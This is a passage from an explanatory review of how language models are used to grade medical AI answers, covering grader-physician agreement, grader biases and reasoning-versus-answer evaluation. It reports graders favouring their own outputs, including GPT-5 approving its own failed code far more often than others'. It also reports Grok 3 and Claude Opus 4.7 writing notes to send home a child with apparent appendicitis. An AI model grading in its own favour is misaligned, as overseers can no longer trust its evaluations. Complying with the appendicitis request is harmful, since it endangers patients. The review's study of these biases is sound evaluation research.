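A grader's agreement with a reference that combines physicians' judgments is not comparable with the agreement between two individual physicians. In the Japanese study, two physicians judged whether each response met each criterion, and their macro-F1 with each other was 0.756. Hisada and colleagues then settled the disagreements with the help of physician co-authors and compared the graders with the final labels. All nine grader set-ups scored higher than the two physicians had with each other, from 0.795 to 0.851.

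The graders were not necessarily more accurate than the physicians. In the simplified example, a grader that is right 85% of the time matches perfect labels 85% of the time, while two physicians who are each right 85% of the time agree with each other only 74.5% of the time. The figures in the Japanese study are close to these.

The physicians' macro-F1 scores against the final labels were 0.858 and 0.898, slightly higher than the best grader's. That comparison favours the physicians, because their verdicts helped decide the labels. The best grader may therefore have been about as accurate as a single physician, but the study can't show whether it was.

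Philipp and colleagues made a fairer comparison. Ten physicians judged 1,000 answers, and each physician was compared with the consensus of the other nine, so nobody's own verdict counted towards the reference. The physicians' average kappa was 0.709. The best model grader, Gemini 3 Flash, came close to that on this task, with a kappa of 0.694 against the consensus of all ten. Two small open models reached only 0.444 and 0.327, so agreement with physicians clearly depends on which model does the grading.

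The Med Evidence Bench comparison is also reasonably fair, because the grader and each physician were compared with what was in effect a majority of three physicians. For the grader, Zhao and colleagues used three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics. They compared each of these physicians with the other two, and a fourth decided wherever those two disagreed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the grader's overall agreement was similar to an individual physician's.

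The senior ophthalmologist who rated the answers to the eye questions had also written the reference answers that the model graders used. The graders may have agreed with him partly because they were working from his view of each question, which the resident who rated the same answers may not have shared.

The evidence on HealthBench is mixed. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.707, slightly higher than the physicians' 0.681, which Agnoli and colleagues say replicates OpenAI's own finding. Hisada and colleagues found the opposite on 52 English HealthBench conversations: their model graders scored 0.667–0.674 and the physicians 0.728. This sample is much smaller, so it does not overturn the first result, but it makes it less certain that model graders generally match physicians on HealthBench.

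The English scores are also far below the Japanese scores of 0.795–0.851. The Japanese labels were adjudicated and the English ones came from individual physicians, which probably explains much of the difference, but the language and many of the criteria differed too.

### When adjudication helps

Adjudication works well if physicians disagree because one of them made a mistake. A physician who missed the sentence recommending a CT scan will probably change her verdict when a colleague points it out. The final label is then more accurate, and a grader that matches it should be counted as correct.

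Having a third physician break ties is less helpful when the criterion is vague or good doctors hold different views. If two physicians disagree about whether a response "explains the risks of treatment clearly enough", the third physician's label mainly records that physician's own standard. A grader might match the label because it applies the same standard, and another grader might lose marks for a defensible verdict.

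If researchers publish only the adjudicated labels, readers can't tell which labels the physicians disagreed on. Reporting the model grader's agreement separately for criteria on which the physicians were unanimous would be more informative. NOHARM's unanimity rule for severe errors follows the same idea.

Physicians in the German study could also choose "abstain" if an answer was outside their expertise. The typical physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine model graders abstained on no more than 0.51% of all answers, and two of the strongest never did. Comparisons between pairs of physicians left out answers on which either had abstained, so the physicians' agreement probably looks better than it would if everyone had been forced to choose.

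## What biases do model graders have, and what reduces them?

A model grader that agrees with physicians on 94% of criteria can still rank two models in the wrong order if enough of its mistakes favour the weaker one.

### Random error and bias

Suppose physicians and a model grader judge two models' responses, with 100 criteria for each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met, according to physicians | 70 | 66 |
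| Grader wrongly marks as not met | 4 | 1 |
| Grader wrongly marks as met | 1 | 6 |
| **Criteria met, according to the grader** | **67** | **71** |

The grader makes only 12 mistakes in 200 judgements, but they show *bias*, or error that tends to go in one direction. Most of them hurt model A or help model B, so B wins.

*Random error* has no such direction. Suppose another grader gets 20% of its verdicts wrong at random, whichever model wrote the response. Over thousands of criteria, it would give A an average of 62 out of 100 and B about 60. The gap shrinks, but the ranking is still right even though this grader agrees with physicians only 80% of the time. Adding more criteria reduces the effect of random error but not of bias.

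### Do graders favour their own answers?

*Self-preference* is a grader's tendency to favour its own answers. It is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had different models grade the same answers. The Stanford-led team used eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, both to answer 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence and to grade the answers. Each grader received all eight answers to a question in random order, without the names of the models that wrote them. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and ranked the eight from best to worst.

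For each answer, the researchers calculated:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the model that wrote the answer

If a model ranks its own answer second and the other graders rank it fifth on average, self-preference is three places. If all eight graders rank the answer first, self-preference is zero.

On average, graders put their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other graders put the same answers (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26).

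| Grader | Self-preference, in places | Extra points for own answers, on the 0–5 scale | Rival answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
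| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The last two columns can be misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above nearly all the others, but the other graders also rated them the best. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers higher than the other graders did, even though it usually put them near the bottom. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers fewer points than the other graders did, probably because it scores strictly, but ranked them more than two places higher than they did.

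The rank measure also limits how much self-preference a grader can show, because no answer can rank above first. The published averages imply that the other graders gave Claude Opus 5's answers an average rank of about 2.0, so its self-preference could hardly have been higher than the 0.97 measured. That figure is therefore not evidence that it grades more fairly than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Ansari and colleagues tested several possible explanations for self-preference. When they removed the five qualities and asked graders only for a ranking, on 100 of the questions, self-preference was 1.26 places. Telling graders which model wrote each answer, on 200 questions, reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. It varied much less between medical specialties than between graders. Graders also favoured the two answers from their own model family by 1.27 places, but this average includes each grader's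 own answer, so it can't show whether they favour the other model in their family.

The same models also played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, with a ninth model as the patient. Graders ranked these conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. Self-preference was smaller here, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, and showed no clear trend as the conversations got longer. In total, the study collected 13,760 judgements.

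A likely explanation is that a model writes and grades answers by the same standard. If that standard requires advice about an embolism to discuss bleeding, the model will include bleeding in its own answer and mark down answers that don't. This would be a preference for certain content rather than for itself, but it would distort a ranking in the same way. Using the same standard could also hide errors, since a model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug may write that dose and then approve it.

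Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear whose rankings are closest to a doctor's. But at least some graders must have misranked their own answers, because the true ranks of eight answers must average 4.5, and the ranks that the graders gave their own answers average about 3.4. Each model answered and graded only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary if the study were repeated.

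Self-preference could affect many published results. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's models are the most common graders in healthcare studies, and the two OpenAI models had the largest self-preference here.

### Do yes-or-no criteria prevent self-preference?

Model graders can favour their own responses even when they only have to decide whether a response meets a specific criterion. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 models on criteria that software can check, such as whether a response contains no commas or whether a program passes a test. Many graders made more mistakes in their own favour. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to approve its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models. Its failures may have been harder to spot, but the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups of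 problems that Pombal and colleagues matched for difficulty.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points out of 100, after allowing for how generously it graded other models. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, overrated itself by nearly 11. These figures were measured against the majority vote of five models, not physicians' verdicts. Only half of the 12 graders showed self-preference, and Meta's two Llama models were less likely to give undeserved credit to themselves than to other models.

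Self-preference was stronger on negative criteria and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals. Yes-or-no criteria therefore don't eliminate self-preference. In a test of grading methods, they led to about as much of it as giving the whole answer one score, but much less than comparing two answers directly.

### Do longer answers score higher?

In the study by Ansari and colleagues, doubling the length of an answer to a physician's question was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. Longer answers may contain more useful advice, so this association is not necessarily bias.

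To test how length affects scores on Med Evidence Bench, Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, normal or detailed responses to 406 cases. Scores rose by 0.058 for every additional 1,000 characters, on a scale where full marks are 1. On the standard scenarios, the systems in second and fourth place were only 0.011 apart, so a modest difference in length could change their order.

When Zhao and colleagues adjusted all ten systems' scores for length, the ranking on the laboratory reports stayed the same. On the standard scenarios, Kimi-K3 overtook Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro for second place, and a different system took fifth place. The adjustment is rough because it applies an estimate from two models to all ten. Asking for more detail also changes what a response says, and a response that adds a necessary test deserves its extra points.

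Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment that gives clearer evidence of bias. Researchers paired long answers with unrelated questions, and some graders still gave the answers high scores.

### Leniency when information is missing

A grader can also be too generous to every model, which makes them all look safer than they are.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) removed the second half of the user's last message from 50 HealthBench conversations. In the case of the woman with the embolism, this might delete the mention of her knee operation. A safe response would point out that information is missing or ask for it, instead of giving a confident answer. Four models from different companies each responded to the 50 conversations, then graded all 200 responses.

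Two independent clinicians judged 50 of the responses. One rated 52% of them appropriately cautious and the other 70%. The four model graders rated between 66% and 84% that way. All four were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The size of the graders' bias depends on which clinician they are compared with.

Some of the shortened messages also made poor tests. Afrasyab counted 14 of the 33 different messages behind these responses as still answerable, so a confident answer to them could be reasonable. However, the gap between the graders and a consensus of the human raters, who included Afrasyab, was wider on the cases where important clinical information was missing, rising from 21 to 29 percentage points.

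The choice of grader also affected the ranking. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own responses overconfident, which placed it second among the four models. The other three graders rated 30% of them overconfident, which moved it to third, close to last place.

General leniency explains part of that difference, because GPT-5.5 also graded the other models more generously than most graders did. After adjusting for this, GPT-5.5 still seemed to favour its own responses by about 10 percentage points, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The change in rank also overstates the difference, because GPT-5.5's second place depended on a single response. When it was the only grader, it approved 43 of its own responses and 42 of those from Grok 4.3.

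### Scores that cluster in the middle

Human raters often avoid the ends of a scale, a habit called *central tendency*. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when models scored clock drawings, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment. The scale runs from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate).

GPT-5 came within one point of the reference score on 92% of 597 drawings. But 57 of the 97 drawings that should have scored 0 got a 1, and only 22 of the 100 that deserved full marks got them. Showing GPT-5 30 scored examples raised its accuracy on the best drawings from 22% to 52%, but only from 35% to 41% on the worst. Removing medical terms from the instructions made its scores less accurate overall.

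Zhang and colleagues studied images, so the effect may differ for written answers. If graders score treatment plans the same way, very good and very bad plans will look more alike than they are, and a dangerous plan may get a middling score instead of a low one. Yes-or-no criteria avoid this because they have no middle score.

### Grading with and without a patient-specific rubric

A grader can reach different conclusions about the same answers when researchers change its instructions. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four open models recommend treatment for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes. The models wrote some recommendations from memory and others with reference documents, which should have improved the recommendations. The same four models then graded every recommendation on seven questions,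 with and without a rubric for that patient.

Without the rubric, the average scores for the seven questions were all between 74 and 78 out of 100. With it, they fell by 8 to 50 points, and the score gap between recommendations written with and without the documents became 1.8 to 5.1 times as large. Scores fell most on whether the treatment met South Korea's insurance reimbursement rules, which a grader may not know unless they are in the rubric.

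The rubric also reversed the ranking of two models. The graders scored Gemma-4's recommendations above Qwen-3.5's on all seven questions without the rubric, but below them with it.

Ansari and colleagues found that removing their rubric barely affected self-preference, and the rankings with and without it agreed on 91.5% of pairs. But that rubric only named general qualities, such as accuracy, and gave the grader no medical facts. Baek and colleagues instead listed what a good plan for the particular patient should contain.

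The results don't show that grading with the rubric is more accurate, because no clinicians graded the recommendations for comparison. Some of the extra spread may also come from the scoring format, since graders gave each item 0, 1 or 2 points with the rubric but chose a single number from 0 to 100 without it.

### One answer at a time, or side by side?

Another way to avoid vague scores is to show a grader two answers and ask which is better. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with two others, testing six open models against experts on German hospital documents, including discharge summaries and letters to cancer patients.

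| Method | Agreement with experts, corrected for chance |
|---|---|
| Score one text at a time | 0.62–0.87 |
| Check a text for errors, pass or fail | 0.52–0.88 |
| Compare two texts side by side | 0.20–0.50 |

*Ranges cover the different graders and sets of instructions.*

Model graders that compare texts side by side can show *position bias*, a tendency to choose whichever text appears in a certain place. Pakull and colleagues showed graders each pair in both orders, and swapping the order changed the graders' choice in 17% to 34% of comparisons.

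The graders also favoured model-written text more than experts did. Experts chose the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b chose it in 66.3%. Self-preference doesn't explain most of this, because other graders favoured the model-written summaries more than the model that wrote them did. They may favour a style that many models share.

The audit used different documents for each method, so it can't prove that side-by-side comparison is worse in general. However, Pombal and colleagues compared grading methods on the same tasks and found that self-preference was also strongest with side-by-side comparison. Together, the two studies are a good reason to prefer grading answers separately.

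Pakull and colleagues then calculated what would change if a well-performing model grader replaced the experts. When scoring one text at a time, it would give a different rating in 57.2% of cases, counting differences of a single point. It would choose a different winner in 41.7% of side-by-side comparisons. In the pass-or-fail task, it would miss about 10% of major and critical errors, and the grader with that miss rate also raised many false alarms.

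When model graders scored one text at a time, their scores also matched the experts' ratings least well where the experts were unanimous. This may reflect a bias toward middle scores, but the measure of agreement is also stricter in those cases because it heavily penalizes any departure from a unanimous rating.

The audit covered only open models that a hospital can run on its own computers, and stronger commercial models might do better. It also used summaries and letters, not answers to diagnostic cases.

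### Do panels of graders help?

Researchers often combine several graders' verdicts in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. This works well only if the graders make different mistakes. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

independent votes = number of graders ÷ (1 + (number of graders − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on general language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, the average correlation between graders was 0.39, so the panel was worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single grader. Kohli estimates that the majority verdict of nine independent graders with the same individual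 error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten graders provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Using models from different families or changing the style of the instructions did not eliminate the errors the graders shared.

Neither study used medical tasks, but Afrasyab's results fit the same pattern. The table shows agreement with the stricter clinician on the 50 responses.

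| Rule for approving a response | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 approves | 0.26 |
| At least two of the four graders approve | 0.30 |
| At least three approve | 0.39 |
| Grok 4.3 approves | 0.55 |
| All four approve | 0.56 |

Using more graders did not make the verdicts more valid here, because most of the graders were too lenient. The sample is too small to show that Grok alone is better than a panel, and the differences were smaller when Afrasyab used the other clinician as the reference. Even when all four graders approved a response, the stricter clinician disagreed about a quarter of the time.

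A panel is still useful because researchers can't know which single grader is best until they have compared them all with human verdicts, and a panel limits the damage from a poor choice. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel from five model families also reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

It is safer to leave out the grades that models give themselves, because self-preference can change a ranking even with eight graders. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth and Claude Sonnet 5 fifth when all eight graders' rankings counted. The published averages imply that the two would swap places without self-grades.

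### Other remedies

Randomising the order of answers is easy and stops position bias from consistently favouring one model. Individual verdicts can still depend on the order, so Pombal and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the winners differed. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers is also easy, but it probably does little to reduce self-preference, because graders favour their own answers even without seeing names.

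More detailed instructions can help or hurt. When Pakull and colleagues added rules defining each quality, every model's ratings of single texts moved further from the experts'. Adding worked examples improved some graders and made others worse. The patient-specific diabetes rubric may have had such a different effect because it supplied medical facts the grader needed, rather than a more precise definition of a word such as "succinct".

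None of these remedies would reveal a mistake that all the graders share, so researchers also need physicians to check a sample of the verdicts. The sample should include every model in the comparison, and they should count wrongly approved and wrongly rejected criteria separately for each model. In the example at the start, checking only model A would suggest that the grader is slightly strict and would miss that it is too lenient with model B.

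The sample also has to be large enough to detect the bias, and smaller biases need larger samples. Afrasyab needed only 50 responses to find a 32-point gap between GPT-5.5 and the stricter clinician. To reliably detect a 4-point bias, like GPT-5's on HealthBench, physicians would have to check roughly 1,000 criteria per model if the grader gets 10% of criteria wrong.

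## Can a right answer rest on poor reasoning?

Even an unbiased grader can give a misleading score if it checks only the diagnosis, because the answer can be right when the reasoning is wrong, and vice versa. These invented examples show the four combinations for the woman who is breathless after her knee replacement.

| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | She has an embolism. The model suspects one because of the operation, the swollen calf, and low oxygen with a clear X-ray. | She has an embolism. The model says so because "breathlessness after surgery is always an embolism". |
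| **Wrong answer** | She has pneumonia, too early to appear on the X-ray. The model ranks embolism first and pneumonia second, and recommends the scan that settles the matter. | She has an embolism. The model diagnoses pneumonia because "the X-ray shows an infection", although the X-ray is clear. |

Language models sometimes reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* describes one such case, as well as a question that Llama-3.3-70B got wrong after partly correct reasoning. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) cites a rheumatoid arthritis study in which a model got 95% of diagnoses right, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its written reasoning.

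A model that reaches the right answer through unsound reasoning may get it wrong when the case changes. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) describes a hypothetical medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student may do well in exams but will miss a diagnosis that depends on a subtle finding in the heart tracing. Similarly, a model that attributes all breathlessness after surgery to embolism will miss a collapsed lung.

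Poor reasoning can also mislead the doctor who reads it, or make her reject good advice. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a rare neurological disease that most of the participating physicians had missed. Its explanation was incoherent and did not support the diagnosis with evidence, so a doctor would have had little reason to believe the diagnosis.

### Strong final diagnoses, weak differentials

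In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do equally well at each stage of a case. They gave 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. For each vignette, the model answered questions about the differential diagnosis, then tests, then the final diagnosis and management, with other reasoning questions along the way. It had to select every option that applied. Each model worked through every vignette three times, and medical students scored the answers.

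A statistical model of the results compared each type of question with those about choosing tests:

| Type of question | Accuracy compared with choosing tests |
|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 8 percentage points lower |
| Management | 5 points higher |
| Other reasoning questions | 8 points higher |
| Final diagnosis | 13 points higher |

According to Medical Economics, the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when given complete information. But on differential diagnosis, they often left more than 80% of the questions without a completely correct answer. Jiang and colleagues call this the clearest empirical argument for scoring the path to a diagnosis as well as the diagnosis.

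Rao and colleagues also combined the five types of question into an index, PrIME-LLM, meant to reward balanced ability. They plotted a model's five accuracy scores on a radar chart, joined the points into a pentagon, and divided its area by the area for a perfect model. If the scores in order around the chart are a, b, c, d and e, this works out as:

PrIME-LLM = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) ÷ 5

A model that scores 0.8 on all five types of question gets an index of 0.64. Another model that also averages 0.8, but scores 1 on three types and 0.5 on two, gets 0.65 if the two weak scores are next to each other on the chart and 0.60 if they are apart. The index therefore depends on the order of the axes and doesn't always reward balance.

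The index also adds little to a simple average. The two measures ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. The index had a wider spread, from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the weakest models, to 0.78 for Grok 4, while average accuracy ran from 0.81 to 0.90. Most of the extra spread comes from multiplying the scores together, since 0.81 squared is 0.66 and 0.90 squared is 0.81. The results for each type of question are more informative than the index.

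### Does strict scoring explain the gap?

The failure rate of over 80% is partly due to strict scoring, which counted an answer as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. If a differential question has ten options and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85^10) and fail the other 80%. A doctor might still find most of the failed lists useful.

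The models' average accuracy of 0.81–0.90 is hard to reconcile with such a high failure rate unless the accuracy measure gave partial credit. On that more lenient measure, accuracy still differed by about 21 points between the final diagnosis and the differential. Strict scoring therefore exaggerates the weakness, which is probably real.

The same pattern appeared on another benchmark with a different scoring method. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. The models averaged 66.6% for diagnosis, 58.8% for treatment and 43.6% for reasoning about the differential. Reasoning was the lowest of the three scores for every model.

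It is less clear that models are worse at this than doctors. Rao and colleagues had no clinicians take the test, so nobody knows how often a doctor would match the MSD Manual's list exactly. They also left optional reasoning settings off, and the newest models they tested are now about a year old.

### Premature closure

Rao and colleagues think models "collapse prematurely" onto one answer while doctors keep several possibilities open. Doctors call this mistake *premature closure*. *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark for patients with several diseases, defines it as no longer considering reasonable alternatives after an initial diagnosis. Premature closure was the most common cognitive factor in a 2005 study of diagnostic errors in internal medicine.

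A doctor who settled on pneumonia for the breathless woman and stopped looking would give antibiotics and never order the scan. A model's response can have the same fault, but *CLIMB* warns that terms from research on human error don't identify what went wrong inside a model. A short differential could result from committing to a diagnosis too early, missing knowledge or a tendency to give brief answers.

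Braitsch and colleagues have more direct evidence because the models in their study had to request information. The cases had three rounds, and the models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two but only 26% in the third. Several requested just one or two items before answering, so they never saw genetic results that affected the treatment. Models that obtained more information tended to score higher.

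Early mistakes often persisted. When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, it gave a fully correct one by the third round 34.4% of the time. Some of these failures occurred because the third round required more detail, not because the model had settled on a diagnosis too early. A model that correctly said "acute myeloid leukaemia" but left out the genetic subtype got only partial credit.

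In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) define premature closure more broadly, as committing to an answer when the information doesn't support a safe one. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 250 MedQA questions with the correct option removed. The models could decline to answer but still chose an option 55–81% of the time.

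On HealthBench questions that lacked important context, the models answered inappropriately 5–36% of the time when there were signs of an emergency and 73–96% of the time when there weren't. Instructing the models to ask for missing information and abstain when unsure reduced premature closure in all five but didn't eliminate it.

These rates measure a slightly different fault from the one that worries Rao and colleagues, which is failing to keep a differential open. In one of Handler and colleagues' examples, a patient with trembling hands gave little background, and Grok 3 responded with a detailed differential and some interim advice. Handler and colleagues counted this as premature closure because the model should have prioritized getting an examination.

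Another of their examples shows that the right diagnosis doesn't guarantee a safe plan. A user described a five-year-old with typical signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied, and such responses sometimes named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. A grader who checked only the diagnosis would have given those responses full marks.

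### Changing the facts

A small change to the facts should reveal whether a model has only memorised a typical case. *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 217 pairs of cases about pregnant women, mothers and children. Three clinicians wrote the cases in the voice of the patient or parent. The second case in each pair changes as few facts as possible to make a different diagnosis correct. For the woman with the knee replacement, the changed version might replace the clear X-ray with one that shows a collapsed lung.

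A model gets credit for *robust accuracy* only if it diagnoses both cases correctly. The *Bias Trap Rate* measures how often it fails the changed case after getting the original right:

Bias Trap Rate = pairs with only the original right ÷ all pairs with the original right

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 178 of the 217 original cases right but missed the changed version of 46 of them, so its Bias Trap Rate was 46/178, or 25.8%.

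| Model | Original case right | Both cases right | Bias Trap Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 60.8% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0% | 45.6% | 40.0% |
| Nemotron 120B | 72.4% | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 27.2% | 50.4% |

Adewuyi and colleagues also built a system that looks up reference material for each important fact in the case. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's robust accuracy to 65.0%, a gain of nine pairs. The grader was another Claude model, Opus 4.5, which may have favoured Claude's answers.

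These results show that a right answer on one case is weak evidence that a model can diagnose a similar one. They are less convincing evidence of *diagnostic fixation*, the researchers' term for sticking with the original diagnosis after the facts change. The Bias Trap Rate counts any wrong answer to the changed case, including a third disease unrelated to the original. The models also answered the two cases separately, so they had no earlier answer to stick to, though the typical version of a disease could still have misled them.

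Accuracy inevitably drops when a model has to get two questions right. If a model had an independent 80% chance of getting each case right, it would get both right 64% of the time and have a Bias Trap Rate of 20%.

In the published counts, GPT-4o, which used the same lookup system, missed 60 of the 167 changed cases whose originals it had got right (35.9%) and 18 of the 50 whose originals it had got wrong (36.0%). Success on the original made no difference, so these counts show no sign of fixation on the original diagnosis. Fixation could still be present if some pairs are easier than others, because a model that gets one case in an easy pair right is more likely to get the other right too, and this could cancel out the effect of fixation. A better test would count how often the model gives the original diagnosis for the changed case.

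### Adding the facts one at a time

*ER-Reason* presents evidence to the model in steps, using 194 cases based on real emergency records. At each step, the model rates how a new finding changes the likelihood of a possible diagnosis, on a scale from −2 to +2, as in the Script Concordance Test. It also ranks the three to five diagnoses under consideration. The cases contain 787 rating items in all.

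In one case, GPT-5.2 Thinking reached the right final diagnosis despite incorrect reasoning. A benchmark that scored only the final answer would not have detected the errors. But which steps count as incorrect depends on the doctors' judgment, and two emergency physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. A third physician settled their disagreements.

Because of this disagreement, *ER-Reason* scores the ratings with a version of kappa that penalizes a one-point difference less than a change of direction. The eight models scored between 0.54 and 0.69. The two physicians' final rankings of the diagnoses correlated at 0.77, while the ranking from the best model, GPT-5.2, correlated at 0.63 with the agreed ranking. This suggests that the models weighed the evidence less like a doctor than a second doctor would.

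GPT-5.2 was also consistent with itself. When it rated a diagnosis as more or less likely, it always moved that diagnosis up or down its ranking to match. Its reasoning could therefore be coherent and still differ from the physicians'.

Models improved a lot when they could read a physician's explanation of each finding. GPT-5.2 Thinking put the right diagnosis first in 70.1% of cases without the explanations and in 88.1% with all those given up to that point. *ER-Reason* suggests that the models' difficulty may lie more in organising and updating their judgements than in missing medical knowledge. But the explanations gave away part of the answer. In one, the physician calls embolism "the least likely diagnosis", which reveals where to rank it. The researchers acknowledge that the explanations may have helped by directing attention to the right disease.

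### Good explanations of wrong answers

Ajmal, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *CLExEval*, had two physicians and two senior medical interns grade written reasoning about 40 rare cases. Each case had five versions with progressively fewer clues. The raters scored seven qualities from 0 to 1, and the published averages for five of them are:

| Quality | GPT-4o-mini | HuatuoGPT-o1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the diagnosis | 0.713 | 0.654 |
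| Reasoning about the differential | 0.876 | 0.552 |
| Use of evidence | 0.888 | 0.725 |
| Depth of justification | 0.874 | 0.719 |
| Clarity of communication | 0.938 | 0.777 |

The other two qualities were clinical plausibility and whether the response was complete without being overloaded.

GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, scored lowest on diagnosis. In the versions with the fewest clues, its diagnostic score averaged 0.453, but its communication score was 0.881. Its score for depth of justification never fell below 0.50, even when the diagnosis was wrong. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small medical model, wrote worse explanations when it failed, so a reader would at least have some warning.

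GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 95.0% on the full cases to 32.5% on the versions with the fewest clues. Ajmal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model relies on descriptive cues, but a doctor would also do worse without the most important findings, and no doctors were tested on the reduced cases. The full cases could also contain the name of the disease, which the researchers removed only from the later versions. It is more worrying that the model's explanations remained so polished as clues were removed.

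Braitsch and colleagues found a similar mismatch in larger models. They scored the thinking text of 17 models with an adapted version of Revised-IDEA, and 91.1% of the scores were at least 6 out of 10, a proposed threshold for high-quality reasoning. Yet fewer than half of all the models' diagnoses were fully correct in either the first or the last round. A review of the thinking text found errors such as premature closure in only 8.8% of cases, so many wrong answers came with reasoning that looked sound.

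In their results, models with higher average reasoning scores tended to have higher overall accuracy, with a correlation of 0.56. The abstract's claim that reasoning scores "decorrelated from accuracy" is therefore too strong. But a high reasoning score did not guarantee high accuracy. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, averaged 8.90 out of 10 for reasoning but 56.4% for accuracy.

A model can also mention the right diagnosis in its reasoning and still give a wrong answer. In *CLExEval*, this happened in 68.6% of GPT-4o-mini's failures. Ajmal and colleagues see this as a failure to commit to the right answer, but a mention is weak evidence of that, since any good differential includes diseases that the writer goes on to reject.

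*MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test to 94 MamaBench responses in which a model had failed to give a usable answer, mostly because it ran out of space while still reasoning. In 75 of them, the model had already explicitly settled on a diagnosis, and in 67 of those it gave the same diagnosis when told to finish. Some apparent diagnostic failures are therefore failures to give an answer in the required form.

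### The case for judging the answer

The strongest evidence that better answers come with better reasoning is from a study of hospital patients. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 300 cases from a South African public hospital. The models' scores for diagnosis and for reasoning had a correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three points or more on a five-point scale. Bassett and colleagues conclude that this rules out superficial pattern matching.

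The correlation between diagnosis and reasoning scores doesn't fully support that conclusion. The same panel of three model graders gave both scores, comparing each response with the specialists' diagnosis and their reasoning for it. The scoring method probably produced much of the correlation, because a response with a different diagnosis could hardly match the specialists' reasoning.

The same study gives a better reason not to infer too much from written explanations. The hospital doctors' notes often lacked a structured differential or any explicit reasoning. That doesn't mean the doctors hadn't considered other diseases, because they were busy and writing for colleagues who could fill in the gaps.

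Models can also leave out steps that they have written elsewhere, as DeepSeek-R1's completeness scores on MedR-Bench showed. A step's absence from the text is therefore weak evidence that the model's reasoning lacked it. False statements are more serious because the reader may act on them.

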